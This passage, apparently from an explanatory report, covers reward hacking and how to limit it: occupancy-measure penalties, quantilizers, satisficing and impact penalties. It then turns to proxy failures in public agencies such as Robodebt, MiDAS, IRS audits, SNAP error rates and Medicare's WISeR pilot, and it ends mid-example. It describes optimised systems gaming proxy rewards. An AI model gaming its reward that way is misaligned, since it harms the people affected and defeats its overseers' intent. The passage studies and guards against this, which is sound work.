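They prefer chi-squared because it increases much more when a new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If the new policy always does something the base policy did once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, but the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. A high enough proxy reward can outweigh 13.8 nats fairly easily.

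One reason to prefer occupancy measures to action distributions is that a small change in actions can have large effects over time. Suppose that an agency's software moves 1% of open cases to enforcement each month, and that cases never return. Optimisation raises this to 2%. The monthly action distribution has moved by only 0.004 nats, but after five years 70% of the cases are in enforcement instead of 45%. A penalty on the occupancy measure would reflect that difference.

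The paper proves that the problem can arise with nearly every penalty on action distributions. For any correlation below 1 and any measure in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but lower on the true one. The theorem does not show that such environments are common.

The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The distinction applies again when a language model uses tools over many steps in an environment that responds to its actions.

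### Tests in traffic, epidemics, glucose control and language models

An occupancy measure is hard to calculate for a large system, so Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The network's output estimates how much more often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy than under the base policy, and the training algorithm lowers the reward accordingly.

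The tests used the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, as well as RLHF. The true objective in the glucose simulation was the patient's health, and in RLHF a large reward model took the place of the true objective. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

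| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Without a penalty, every system fell far below its base policy, so any of these limits was much better than none. In the glucose simulation, the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement, while chi-squared on occupancy gained 86% of what training on the true reward would have gained. Most of that gain came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The language-model experiment tested chi-squared alone, and the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.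 The researchers did not train on the large reward model directly because, with enough optimisation pressure, a system could hack that too.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the second network had received too little training. As a result, ORPO's policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached, where the guarantee does not apply. Training the network more reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

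They also replaced the lower bound with an exact worst case. Their method considers every possible true reward with the assumed correlation and maximises the lowest average that any of them would give. With the proxy reward standardised and P standing for its average under the new policy, the objective is

ρ · P − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) − P²).

On this measure, the agency's best policy gives 90.5% of reviews to B and 9.5% to C. Its guaranteed true average and its actual true average are both 48.6, because all the rewards under consideration have the same average under this policy.

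Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same four settings and a small grid, and reported better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive returns on the true reward. The first result is less surprising than the second because their method optimises worst-case returns. A variant that assumed a known list of reward features lost part of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list.

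### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, the *quantilizer*. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that is told to win money on the stock market and does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions that the base policy might produce by proxy reward and keeps the top fraction *q* of the base policy's probability. It then picks at random from these actions, in the base policy's proportions, rather than looking for the most profitable one. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in the same proportions.

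No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that an action does, and it is never negative, then

Σ π(*a*) · *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ π₀(*a*) · *h*(*a*).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base policy. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what *h* is, so it is useful against harms that designers have not thought of. *Embedded Agency* compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably safe, even though the person choosing cannot tell whether any particular apple is rotten.

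With *q* = 0.4, the agency keeps all the C reviews (2% of the base policy) and all the B reviews (38%). Dividing by 0.4 gives shares of 5% and 95%.

| *q* | C | B | A | Proxy average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 2% | 38% | 60% | 76.8 | 33.6 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 102 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 108 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 140 | −60 |

If each C review does 60 units of harm and other reviews do none, expected harm rises from 1.2 under the base policy to 3, 12 and 60. These are exactly 1/*q* times the base figure, so the guarantee cannot be tighter.

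Taylor also proved that, when no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*, quantilizing earns the most proxy reward possible. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* concludes that varying *q* gives the best available trade-offs between proxy reward and the guaranteed limit on harm. The claims example illustrates this. The KL penalty with β = 20 makes C reviews twelve times as common and recovers 104.4 per review. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes them only ten times as common but recovers 108 per review, and its true average is also higher, at 36 compared with 25.5.

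In this example, the cap on C reviews did slightly better than the best quantilizer, at 57.6 per review against 54, but the agency had to know what C reviews were and count them correctly. The quantilizer works without that knowledge. If the agency later discovers that C reviews do harm, it can add the cap.

### Stopping at good enough

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The agency could set a target of 100 recovered per review and stop optimising once it reaches that target. The result would depend on how the system searches, as with Moskovitz and colleagues' proxy points. Reviewing only B claims meets the target and has a true average of 60, but splitting reviews equally between A and C also meets it and has a true average of −20.

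A satisficer becomes safer if its search starts from known behaviour. Suppose the software draws claims at random in the base policy's proportions and reviews the first one expected to recover at least 100. It then reviews B and C claims in the ratio 38 to 2, the same policy as the quantilizer with *q* = 0.4. Sampling from the base policy provides the protection, and the modest target helps by keeping the selected fraction large.

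### Charging for side effects

An *impact penalty* applies to changes in the world rather than changes in behaviour. The system receives its proxy reward minus a penalty for how much the world differs from how it would have been if the system had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a version that measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer achieve goals that need an intact vase, so it receives a penalty even though nobody wrote a rule about vases.

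The difficulty is choosing what to measure. If the benefits agency penalises changes in claimants' income, a review that recovers 140 incurs more than twice the penalty of one that recovers 60. But at a penalty of 0.5 per unit, the net rewards are 30, 50 and 70, so C still ranks first. Above 1 per unit, every review has a negative reward and the best policy is to review nobody. The penalty discourages the intended result, recovering money, as much as the side effects. A penalty for missed rent payments might separate C from B, but someone would have to identify that harm beforehand.

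Doing nothing is also a questionable baseline for a public body. If an agency has underpaid a claimant, doing nothing leaves the claimant underpaid, and a penalty on changes from that baseline would also apply to correcting the error.

### When the base policy is already harmful

Every method that starts from a base policy inherits that policy's faults. Suppose the agency's existing routine gave 50% of reviews to A, 30% to B and 20% to C, for a true average of 16. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.4 would split its reviews equally between B and C, for a true average of zero. Any value of *q* below 1 lowers the true average, because the discarded reviews are better than average.

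Under this routine, the correlation between money recovered and public value is about −0.53, so money recovered would not count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This is an advantage of the definition, but applying it requires some measurements of public value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related point that KL penalties in language models rely on a reference policy that already performs well. Many other settings have no such policy.

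Repetition also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. If the software quantilizes ten decisions in a row with *q* = 0.4, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become about 9,500 (2.5¹⁰) times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking whole sequences and quantilizing once limits the increase to a factor of 2.5 again, but requires a score for every sequence. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing system has no particular reason to use quantilization in new systems it builds.

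### Gains that the limit gives up

A strict limit can rule out improvements along with harm. In the epidemic simulation, limiting the chi-squared divergence in occupancy achieved only 11% of the possible gain over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet their bound never rises above zero. These methods cannot find an improvement that requires something the base policy never did, such as sending claimants a new kind of letter.

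Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how serious this is in four small grid environments. For each of ten training runs, they took a safe base policy, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. They then looked for any penalty strength that would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. The penalty had to be high enough to deter hacking but low enough that the true-reward policy was still worth adopting.

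On one grid, no such strength existed in any run. On the other three, the share of runs with such a strength depended on the divergence and on how the researchers added randomness to the policies. With the chi-squared divergence, the shares on those three grids were 60%, 40% and 30% under one kind of randomness, and 0%, 100% and 0% under another.

A penalty that passes this test may still be unsafe. In the claims example, a KL penalty with β = 20 ranks reviewing only B above both the base policy and reviewing only C. But the system can also choose mixtures, and the mixture with the highest penalised score gives 24% of reviews to C and has a true average of 25.5.

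Opryshko and colleagues instead limit which observations the system learns from. Whenever an observed reward differs from the system's prediction, the system simulates further training with and without that observation, and discards the observation if the policy trained with it scores lower under the current reward estimate. In seven simulated tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it cannot reject an exploit that already scores well under the current estimate.

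### Choosing the limit without seeing the true objective

Every good setting in the claims example came from looking at the column for public value, which the agency does not have. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that appears to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The agency would see its recoveries rise from 102 to 108 as *q* fell from 0.4 to 0.1, but would not see that public value had dropped by a third. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilizing system might adjust its own threshold as it learns. Marklund and colleagues' result on limited capability has the same gap.

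Laidlaw and colleagues' formula replaces this choice with an estimate of the correlation, which is easy to get wrong. If the agency assumed a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.50, it would give 17% of reviews to C and its true average would be 39. If it estimated the correlation by having experts value 50 past reviews, there is a 36% chance that the sample would contain no C reviews. Money and value would then agree perfectly in the sample, the formula would set the penalty to zero, and the software would review only C claims. Liu and colleagues say that ORPO's experiments avoided this problem by selecting the setting with the best true return, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They chose their own settings by worst-case return, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to select the correlation.

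The agency could instead loosen the limit in small steps and pay experts to value a random sample of reviews at each step. This can be expensive when the gains are small. Experts would have to value about 620 reviews under each policy to distinguish the KL penalty's best result of 36.8 from the base policy's 33.6 by two standard errors.

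## Choosing what a public agency's system should maximise

Experts can value a sample of reviews only if someone has told them what counts as value. A company can decide that for itself, but a public agency starts from a law. The law usually states a broad duty, which officials turn into a number in several steps.

### From a statute to a score

Suppose that a statute requires the benefits agency to pay every claimant correctly. The ministry wants a target that it can report each year, so it chooses lower losses from overpayment. The agency finds a related record, the sums that claimants repaid after past reviews, and a developer uses those sums as the *label*, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The model then scores each new claim by its expected repayment, and staff review the claims with the highest scores. The ministry's target leaves out underpayments, and the developer's label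 also counts repayments that the agency should never have demanded as successes.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a *measurement model*, which uses the available records to estimate what decision-makers care about, from a *prediction model*, which forecasts that estimate for new cases. Developers can test the prediction model on cases it has not seen, but they can't test the measurement model this way because nobody has recorded the true outcome. High accuracy is therefore little indication of whether the label was a good choice. The paper reviews 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, and 66 of them treated the label as if it were the real target.

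They recommend, among other checks, the *oracle test*, which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in research on child welfare. The test involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. At the benefits agency, a perfect forecast of repayments would direct every review to C claimants, so a more accurate model would not help.

The real systems below went through similar steps. Some of them learned from data, while others applied rules that people had written.

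| System | Public purpose | Number used in its place | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care programme at a US hospital | Help the patients with the greatest health needs | Predicted medical cost | Learned from records |
| Research models for US tax audits | Collect the tax that people owe | Chance of an error, or expected amount | Learned from past audits |
| Robodebt, Australia | Pay the right benefit each fortnight | Annual income divided by 26 | Fixed formula |
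| MiDAS, Michigan | Find fraud in unemployment claims | Mismatched records and unanswered questions | Fixed rules |
| English hospital targets | Prompt, good care | Share of patients treated within a time limit | Fixed target, to which managers and staff adapted |

### What is particular to government

Legislators who disagree can still pass a law together if its wording is broad enough. Some may want less fraud and others less hardship, and the law can list both as goals. Whoever writes the system's score must decide how much hardship to accept for a given reduction in fraud, a question the legislature left open. The epidemic simulation raised the same difficulty, since a health minister might have preferred the policy that the researchers counted as a failure.

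Public agencies also lack the warning that businesses get when dissatisfied customers leave. Readers who dislike a website go elsewhere, and the publisher eventually notices. People who live on benefits cannot take their claims to another agency, so bad decisions don't reduce the number of claimants in the same way.

A legal entitlement belongs to one person, and gains to other people do not cancel it. Suppose a new rule corrects 50 underpayments of 100 each and wrongly stops one person's payment of 1,000. The total improves by 4,000, but the agency still owes that person 1,000. Entitlements therefore work more like constraints than like terms in a sum, and they apply to each case rather than to the average.

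Finally, the people whom an error hurts most are often the least able to contest it, which can distort the agency's records. For example, an agency might carry out 100 reviews in each of two groups of claimants. In each group, reviewers find 20 genuine debts and mistakenly demand money from 10 other people. If the first group gets eight of these mistakes overturned and the second gets one overturned, the records will show 22 debts in the first group and 29 in the second. A system that learns from these records will send more reviews to the second group, although both groups had the same number of genuine debts.

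### Five sources of bias in a label

Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways a label can differ systematically from the outcome that matters. The examples come from the invented agency.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label measures something other than the real target | The record counts money repaid, whether or not the claimant owed it |
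| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes | Claimants who received debt advice fell behind less often |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for cases that received a particular decision | The agency knows the overpayment only on claims that it reviewed |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some groups over others | Staff reviewed far more claims in one district |
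| Confounding | Something outside the records affected both decision and outcome | A caseworker heard distress on the telephone and chose not to review |

Measurement error can affect any label, but the other four problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it, as it does in most public services.

Intervention effects are easy to overlook because the data may be accurate. Suppose half the families in one group would fall into rent arrears without advice, but only 10% would with it. The agency has advised 80% of them, so its records show arrears of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. A second group has never received advice, and 25% of its families fall into arrears. A model trained on these records ranks the second group as riskier. If the agency moves its advisers there, arrears in the first group rise to 50%. The agency needed to predict what would happen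 to each family without advice, which the label didn't record.

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate that missing outcome, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that they can't fully correct the estimate if caseworkers acted on unrecorded information. An agency can use their framework to find a fault in the label before training starts, but the framework excludes systems that learn over many rounds, so it doesn't describe how an adaptive loop might enlarge the fault later.

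### Medical cost in place of medical need

The best-known study of label choice, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial model that hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The model predicted each patient's future medical cost. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for a programme with additional nursing and easier appointments. The study used the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

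The model did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But among patients at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicted cost therefore gave lower scores to patients whose needs were not being met, as if they were healthier. If the hospital had given places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White patients until the difference in health at the threshold disappeared, the share of Black patients above the threshold would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

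The researchers then trained new models on the same records and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a later test with the model's manufacturer, a label that combined health and cost reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

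This is outcome measurement error in a very pure form, since even a perfect prediction of cost would have kept the gap. The study is also an example of what Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*, comparing a model's predictions with several outcomes that experts consider relevant. It establishes that the new label was much better than cost, but not that it equals need. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a count of conditions may still understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor.

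### Any error, or the most money

A tax authority that wants to find mistakes could look for the returns most likely to contain one or for those with the most unpaid tax. These similar-sounding aims can lead it to audit different people. In this invented example, the authority can audit only one of two returns.

| Return | Chance of an error | Expected tax recovered | Cost of the audit | Tax recovered per dollar spent |
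|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, simple | 80% | 800 | 100 | 8 |
| High income, complex | 30% | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4 |

A system that maximises the chance of finding an error selects the first return, while one that maximises revenue selects the second, even after the cost of the audit is subtracted. If managers judge the system by revenue per dollar spent, it selects the first again.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested this choice in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using real returns and audits from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 2010 to 2014. Models that predicted whether a return contained a substantial error shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers as the models became more flexible. Models that predicted the amount of unpaid tax shifted audits substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. Focusing narrowly on return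 on investment shifted audits away from high-income taxpayers again.

Selective labels and selection bias affect such research because ordinary audit files cover only returns that somebody found suspicious. The IRS also audits some returns at random, which gave the researchers outcomes for a representative sample.

The choice of objective affects racial disparities too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated taxpayers' race from names and addresses, because the IRS does not ask for it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. In their simulations, selecting returns by total unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Those rates tended to rise when the objective was either to avoid audits that find nothing or to look for wrongly claimed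 refundable credits rather than all unpaid tax.

In these studies, the objective that raised more revenue also moved audits away from people with lower incomes, so the authority did not have to give up revenue for fairness. But complex returns need skilled auditors, and an office without enough of them may have to audit simple returns, whichever returns its model selects.

### Fixed rules can fail in the same way

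Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. It compared the tax office's record of each person's annual income with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. The law based benefits on fortnightly income. If a person did not supply details such as old payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

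Suppose a benefit pays 600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. Somebody earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims the benefit only during the other half, when they earn nothing. The correct payment is 13 × 600 = 7,800. Their annual income is 26,000, which averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the formula allows only 200 a fortnight, or a total of 2,600. The difference becomes a debt of 5,200 for a person who reported everything correctly.

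The formula would have been harmless for people with steady earnings, but it failed for those with intermittent work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. They also had to disprove the debt with documents that could be several years old. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the government's claimed debts at about 1.73 billion Australian dollars, from some 433,000 people.

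Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Until 2015, the system could make fraud findings without human involvement. It compared workers' records with employers' records to find differences, and could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. The system then sent a questionnaire and could treat a late or missing reply as evidence of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which neither a mismatch nor a missed reply establishes, because the employer may have made the mistake or the questionnaire may have gone to an old address.

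In 2017, the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud decisions. It found errors in about 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Many accounts quote a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automatic decisions. Staff involvement may not explain all of the difference in error rates, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, almost half of the decisions were wrong, so a person's participation is weak protection if that person works from the same mismatch.

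Both systems replaced the legal question with a number that was easier to compute. Neither searched for a higher score, so this was not reward hacking in the sense used for adaptive systems. Any adaptive loop was in the organisations around them. The Australian government had included Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, which gave officials a reason to keep a formula that produced debts.

### Targets that improved services and invited gaming

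From about 2000, the British government set strict waiting-time targets for hospitals in England. Emergency departments were to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival, and other targets limited the wait for planned treatment. The government published ratings of each hospital trust, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs.

There is good evidence of gaming. In 2001, the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting the records of nearly 6,000 patients. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected further examples. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of treating them within four hours, because the wait was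 counted only from when they entered.

There is also good evidence that patients benefited. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime, and found that the English targets shortened waits for planned treatment. It found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that the four-hour target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their mortality by 14%, even though it distorted medical decisions and led doctors to admit more people.

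Both sets of findings can be true. The target described good care poorly, but waiting is itself harmful, and many ways of shortening a wait also help the patient. Examples of gaming show that staff found ways to improve the measured wait without helping patients, but only a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the target can show whether the gaming outweighed the helpful changes.

### Food-stamp penalties and the error rate

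A public agency often adopts its funder's performance measure. In the United States, the federal government funds food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), and the states administer them. A state's *payment error rate* is its overpayments and underpayments, most of them caused by mistakes, as a percentage of the benefits it pays. According to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), this rate will determine the share of benefits each state must fund from October 2027.

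| Error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Over 10% | 15% |

The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, and only nine states were below 6%. For the first year of the new rule, states may use their rate for either 2025 or 2026.

The error rate is a better proxy than money recovered, because it also counts underpayments. But the steps in the scale create odd incentives. A state that distributes a billion dollars a year would save $50 million by cutting its rate from 10.1% to 9.9%. It would save nothing by cutting the rate from 9.9% to 8.1%, even though that would correct nine times as much in payment errors.

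The rate also covers only households that receive benefits. Wrongful refusals count towards a separate measure, which does not affect the state's share. Suppose a state pays equal benefits to 1,000 households. It gets 5% of the money wrong for the 900 with steady incomes and 40% for the 100 whose wages vary from week to week. The overall rate is 8.5%, and the state pays 10% of the costs. If stricter paperwork drives away half of the second group, but the state's accuracy for each kind of household stays the same, the rate falls to 6.8% and the state's share to 5%. If it drives away the whole group, the rate falls to 5% and the state pays nothing.

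States are now buying AI tools to lower the rate. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reported in November 2026 that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had invested in tools that flag possible problems in cases. The article quotes a financial adviser who is concerned that stricter checks could cut spending by making benefits harder for eligible people to get. According to News From The States, Michigan's tool checks cases line by line so that staff can correct payments before the money goes out. Marketplace calls the systems that states are buying untested, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates warn there is little evidence of safeguards. The software company SAS uses the coming charges to sell its own product, which one employee says has gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have".

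Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a contractor to find SNAP errors with machine learning. The state's average error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61% in successive reports, but those figures run only to May 2026, before the state signed the contract in September. They therefore don't measure the tool's effect, although WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that the effort increased errors.

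Supporters of the penalties argue that states had little reason to be careful with federal money. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026), a commentary that favours the penalties, cites a survey in which states reported more training, stronger quality checks and new technology. These reports are evidence of effort, and some of that effort should reduce real mistakes. To find out whether a lower error rate means better service, a state would also have to track wrongful refusals and eligible people who give up.

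### Paying contractors from averted spending

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, has written its incentive into contracts. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has applied to more than a dozen procedures in six states. Doctors can request approval beforehand or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to help review these requests and claims against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review every refusal.

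The federal agency in charge is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* and CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) set out how the companies earn money. An approval earns nothing. A refused request for approval, which CMS calls a *non-affirmation*, earns a payment if it meets these conditions:

- It is the initial decision on that provider's request for that item and patient, or the first for at least 120 days. A refused resubmission counts only if missing data alone had disqualified the earlier decision.
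- The provider has not won approval by resubmitting within 120 days.
- Medicare has not paid a related claim after a successful appeal.
- The provider was not exempt from review, and no earlier approval was still in force.
- The request contains the data that CMS needs to calculate the payment.

The payment starts from a regional benchmark, usually Medicare's average spending in the state on encounters involving the item during the previous 12 months, adjusted to current local prices. CMS applies a discount for savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already making. It then applies a payment rate, which sets the company's share, and a quality multiplier based on accuracy and timeliness. For claims reviewed after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid. A company is paid only once per patient for an item and bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions.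 CMS can take the payment back if a later appeal succeeds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the benchmark is $2,000, the discount removes 10%, the payment rate is 15% and the quality multiplier is 1. A refusal that stands earns the company 2,000 × 0.9 × 0.15 = $270, whether it was right or wrong. If providers overturn 70% of wrongful refusals, each wrongful refusal earns $81 on average. The company therefore gains from a wrongful refusal mainly when the doctor or patient gives up. An appeal offers limited help then, because it concerns a denied claim, and there is no claim unless the doctor provides the treatment and bills for it.

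The quality multiplier counters this incentive. A company with 1,000 correct refusals earns $270,000, and another 100 wrongful ones would add $8,100. If audits then cut the multiplier to 0.95, the company would lose 5% of the combined $278,100, or $13,905. The wrongful refusals would therefore be profitable on average only if the chance of that cut were below about 58%. The cost of handling resubmissions lowers this threshold further. Whether the safeguards outweigh the incentive depends on the actual rates and on how many errors the audits find.

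Providers who submit at least ten requests and get at least 90% of them approved can become exempt. This spares careful doctors much paperwork, but it also means that the company's own decisions help determine which providers it stops reviewing and therefore which ones stop generating payments.

None of these terms requires software that learns from payments. A company could still adapt to them by choosing different staff, thresholds and tools, as the English hospitals adapted to their targets.

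Early evidence is more about administrative problems than wrongful refusals. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. Another had shown "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Two companies blamed launch problems, which they said they had largely fixed. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

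A background paper by WISeR's opponents on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) claims, citing testimonials, that companies often meet the three-day limit by issuing an initial refusal. If that is right, the companies' share of savings may not be the main cause of these refusals. A refusal that the provider soon overturns earns the company nothing but still meets the limit, so the timeliness measure could also lead companies to refuse.

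Supporters can point to real waste. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and some of the procedures under review carry risks for patients. The objection is to the measure that determines the companies' pay. Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they don't earn more by refusing. CMS could pay the WISeR companies the same way, or pay them equally for correct approvals and correct refusals, though either change would give them less reason to look hard for waste.

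### What exactly is wrong with a proxy

Officials who work without software also use proxies, so these cases are not a general argument against using proxies. A caseworker may rely on an applicant's manner or on how busy the office is, and nobody can read the weights the caseworker gives these things. A written objective is easier to examine if the agency lets people see it. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with health because the model had a definite label, and anyone can work out from CMS's published terms how much a wrongful refusal might earn.

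In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth starts from a similar doubt. He argues that leaving things out can't be the whole problem, because every proxy leaves things out by definition, and proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. He asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He finds the compactness condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model unsatisfactory because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies plainly fail in those cases too.

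Neth proposes two other conditions, both about features of the world that the proxy ignores:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best attainable state has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than the present one.

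Both results rely on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that full optimisation drives ignored features to their minimum. Actual Balance is especially useful for public bodies because it needs no agreed weights, only a ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete. People who disagree about how to weigh fraud against hardship might still agree that a benefits office that explains nothing is worse than the one they have. If so, they have a reason not to maximise recoveries without limit.

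Neth's conditions concern the long run, when optimisation has gone as far as it can, and do not predict how soon a proxy starts to do harm. That is one way to reconcile them with the evidence from the English hospitals, where professional standards and other rules probably kept the unmeasured parts of care well above their minimum.

He also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best attainable outcome minus the value of the outcome that the proxy selects. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present outcome minus the value of the outcome that the proxy selects. For the benefits agency, the ideal loss is 60 − (−60) = 120 per review, and the actual loss is 33.6 − (−60) = 93.6. Finding out the true value and maximising that instead would therefore justify spending up to 120 per review, in the same units.

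Most agencies can't get that knowledge, however much they spend. Neth suggests a more practical approach, which is to build the best available proxy, optimise it, stop when the true outcome gets worse and then look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether the true outcome is rising or falling, and he considers this a plausible remedy in public policy. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the first step may already do harm, and he acknowledges that there may be legal or institutional reasons to continue. For example, a ministry that has already budgeted for the savings has a reason to continue. Officials also have to learn about the harm, which is unlikely if their main evidence is the number of people who appeal.

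## When an agency learns only from the cases it chose to examine

An agency's record of errors has the same kind of gap as its record of appeals, since it covers only the claims that staff reviewed. These *selective labels* can widen the gap in an adaptive loop, because the current model picks which claims staff review, and developers train the next model on the findings without learning whether the other claims were correct.

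### Two districts with the same error rate

Suppose an agency pays benefits in two districts of equal size, North and South, and 10% of claims are wrong in each. Staff have reviewed 600 claims in North and 400 in South, so they have recorded 60 errors in North and 40 in South. The agency can now do 100 reviews a week, and its software assigns all of them to the district with more recorded errors.

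| After | Reviews in North | Errors in North | Reviews in South | Errors in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 60 | 400 | 40 |
| 1 week | 700 | 70 | 400 | 40 |
| 5 weeks | 1,100 | 110 | 400 | 40 |
| 10 weeks | 1,600 | 160 | 400 | 40 |

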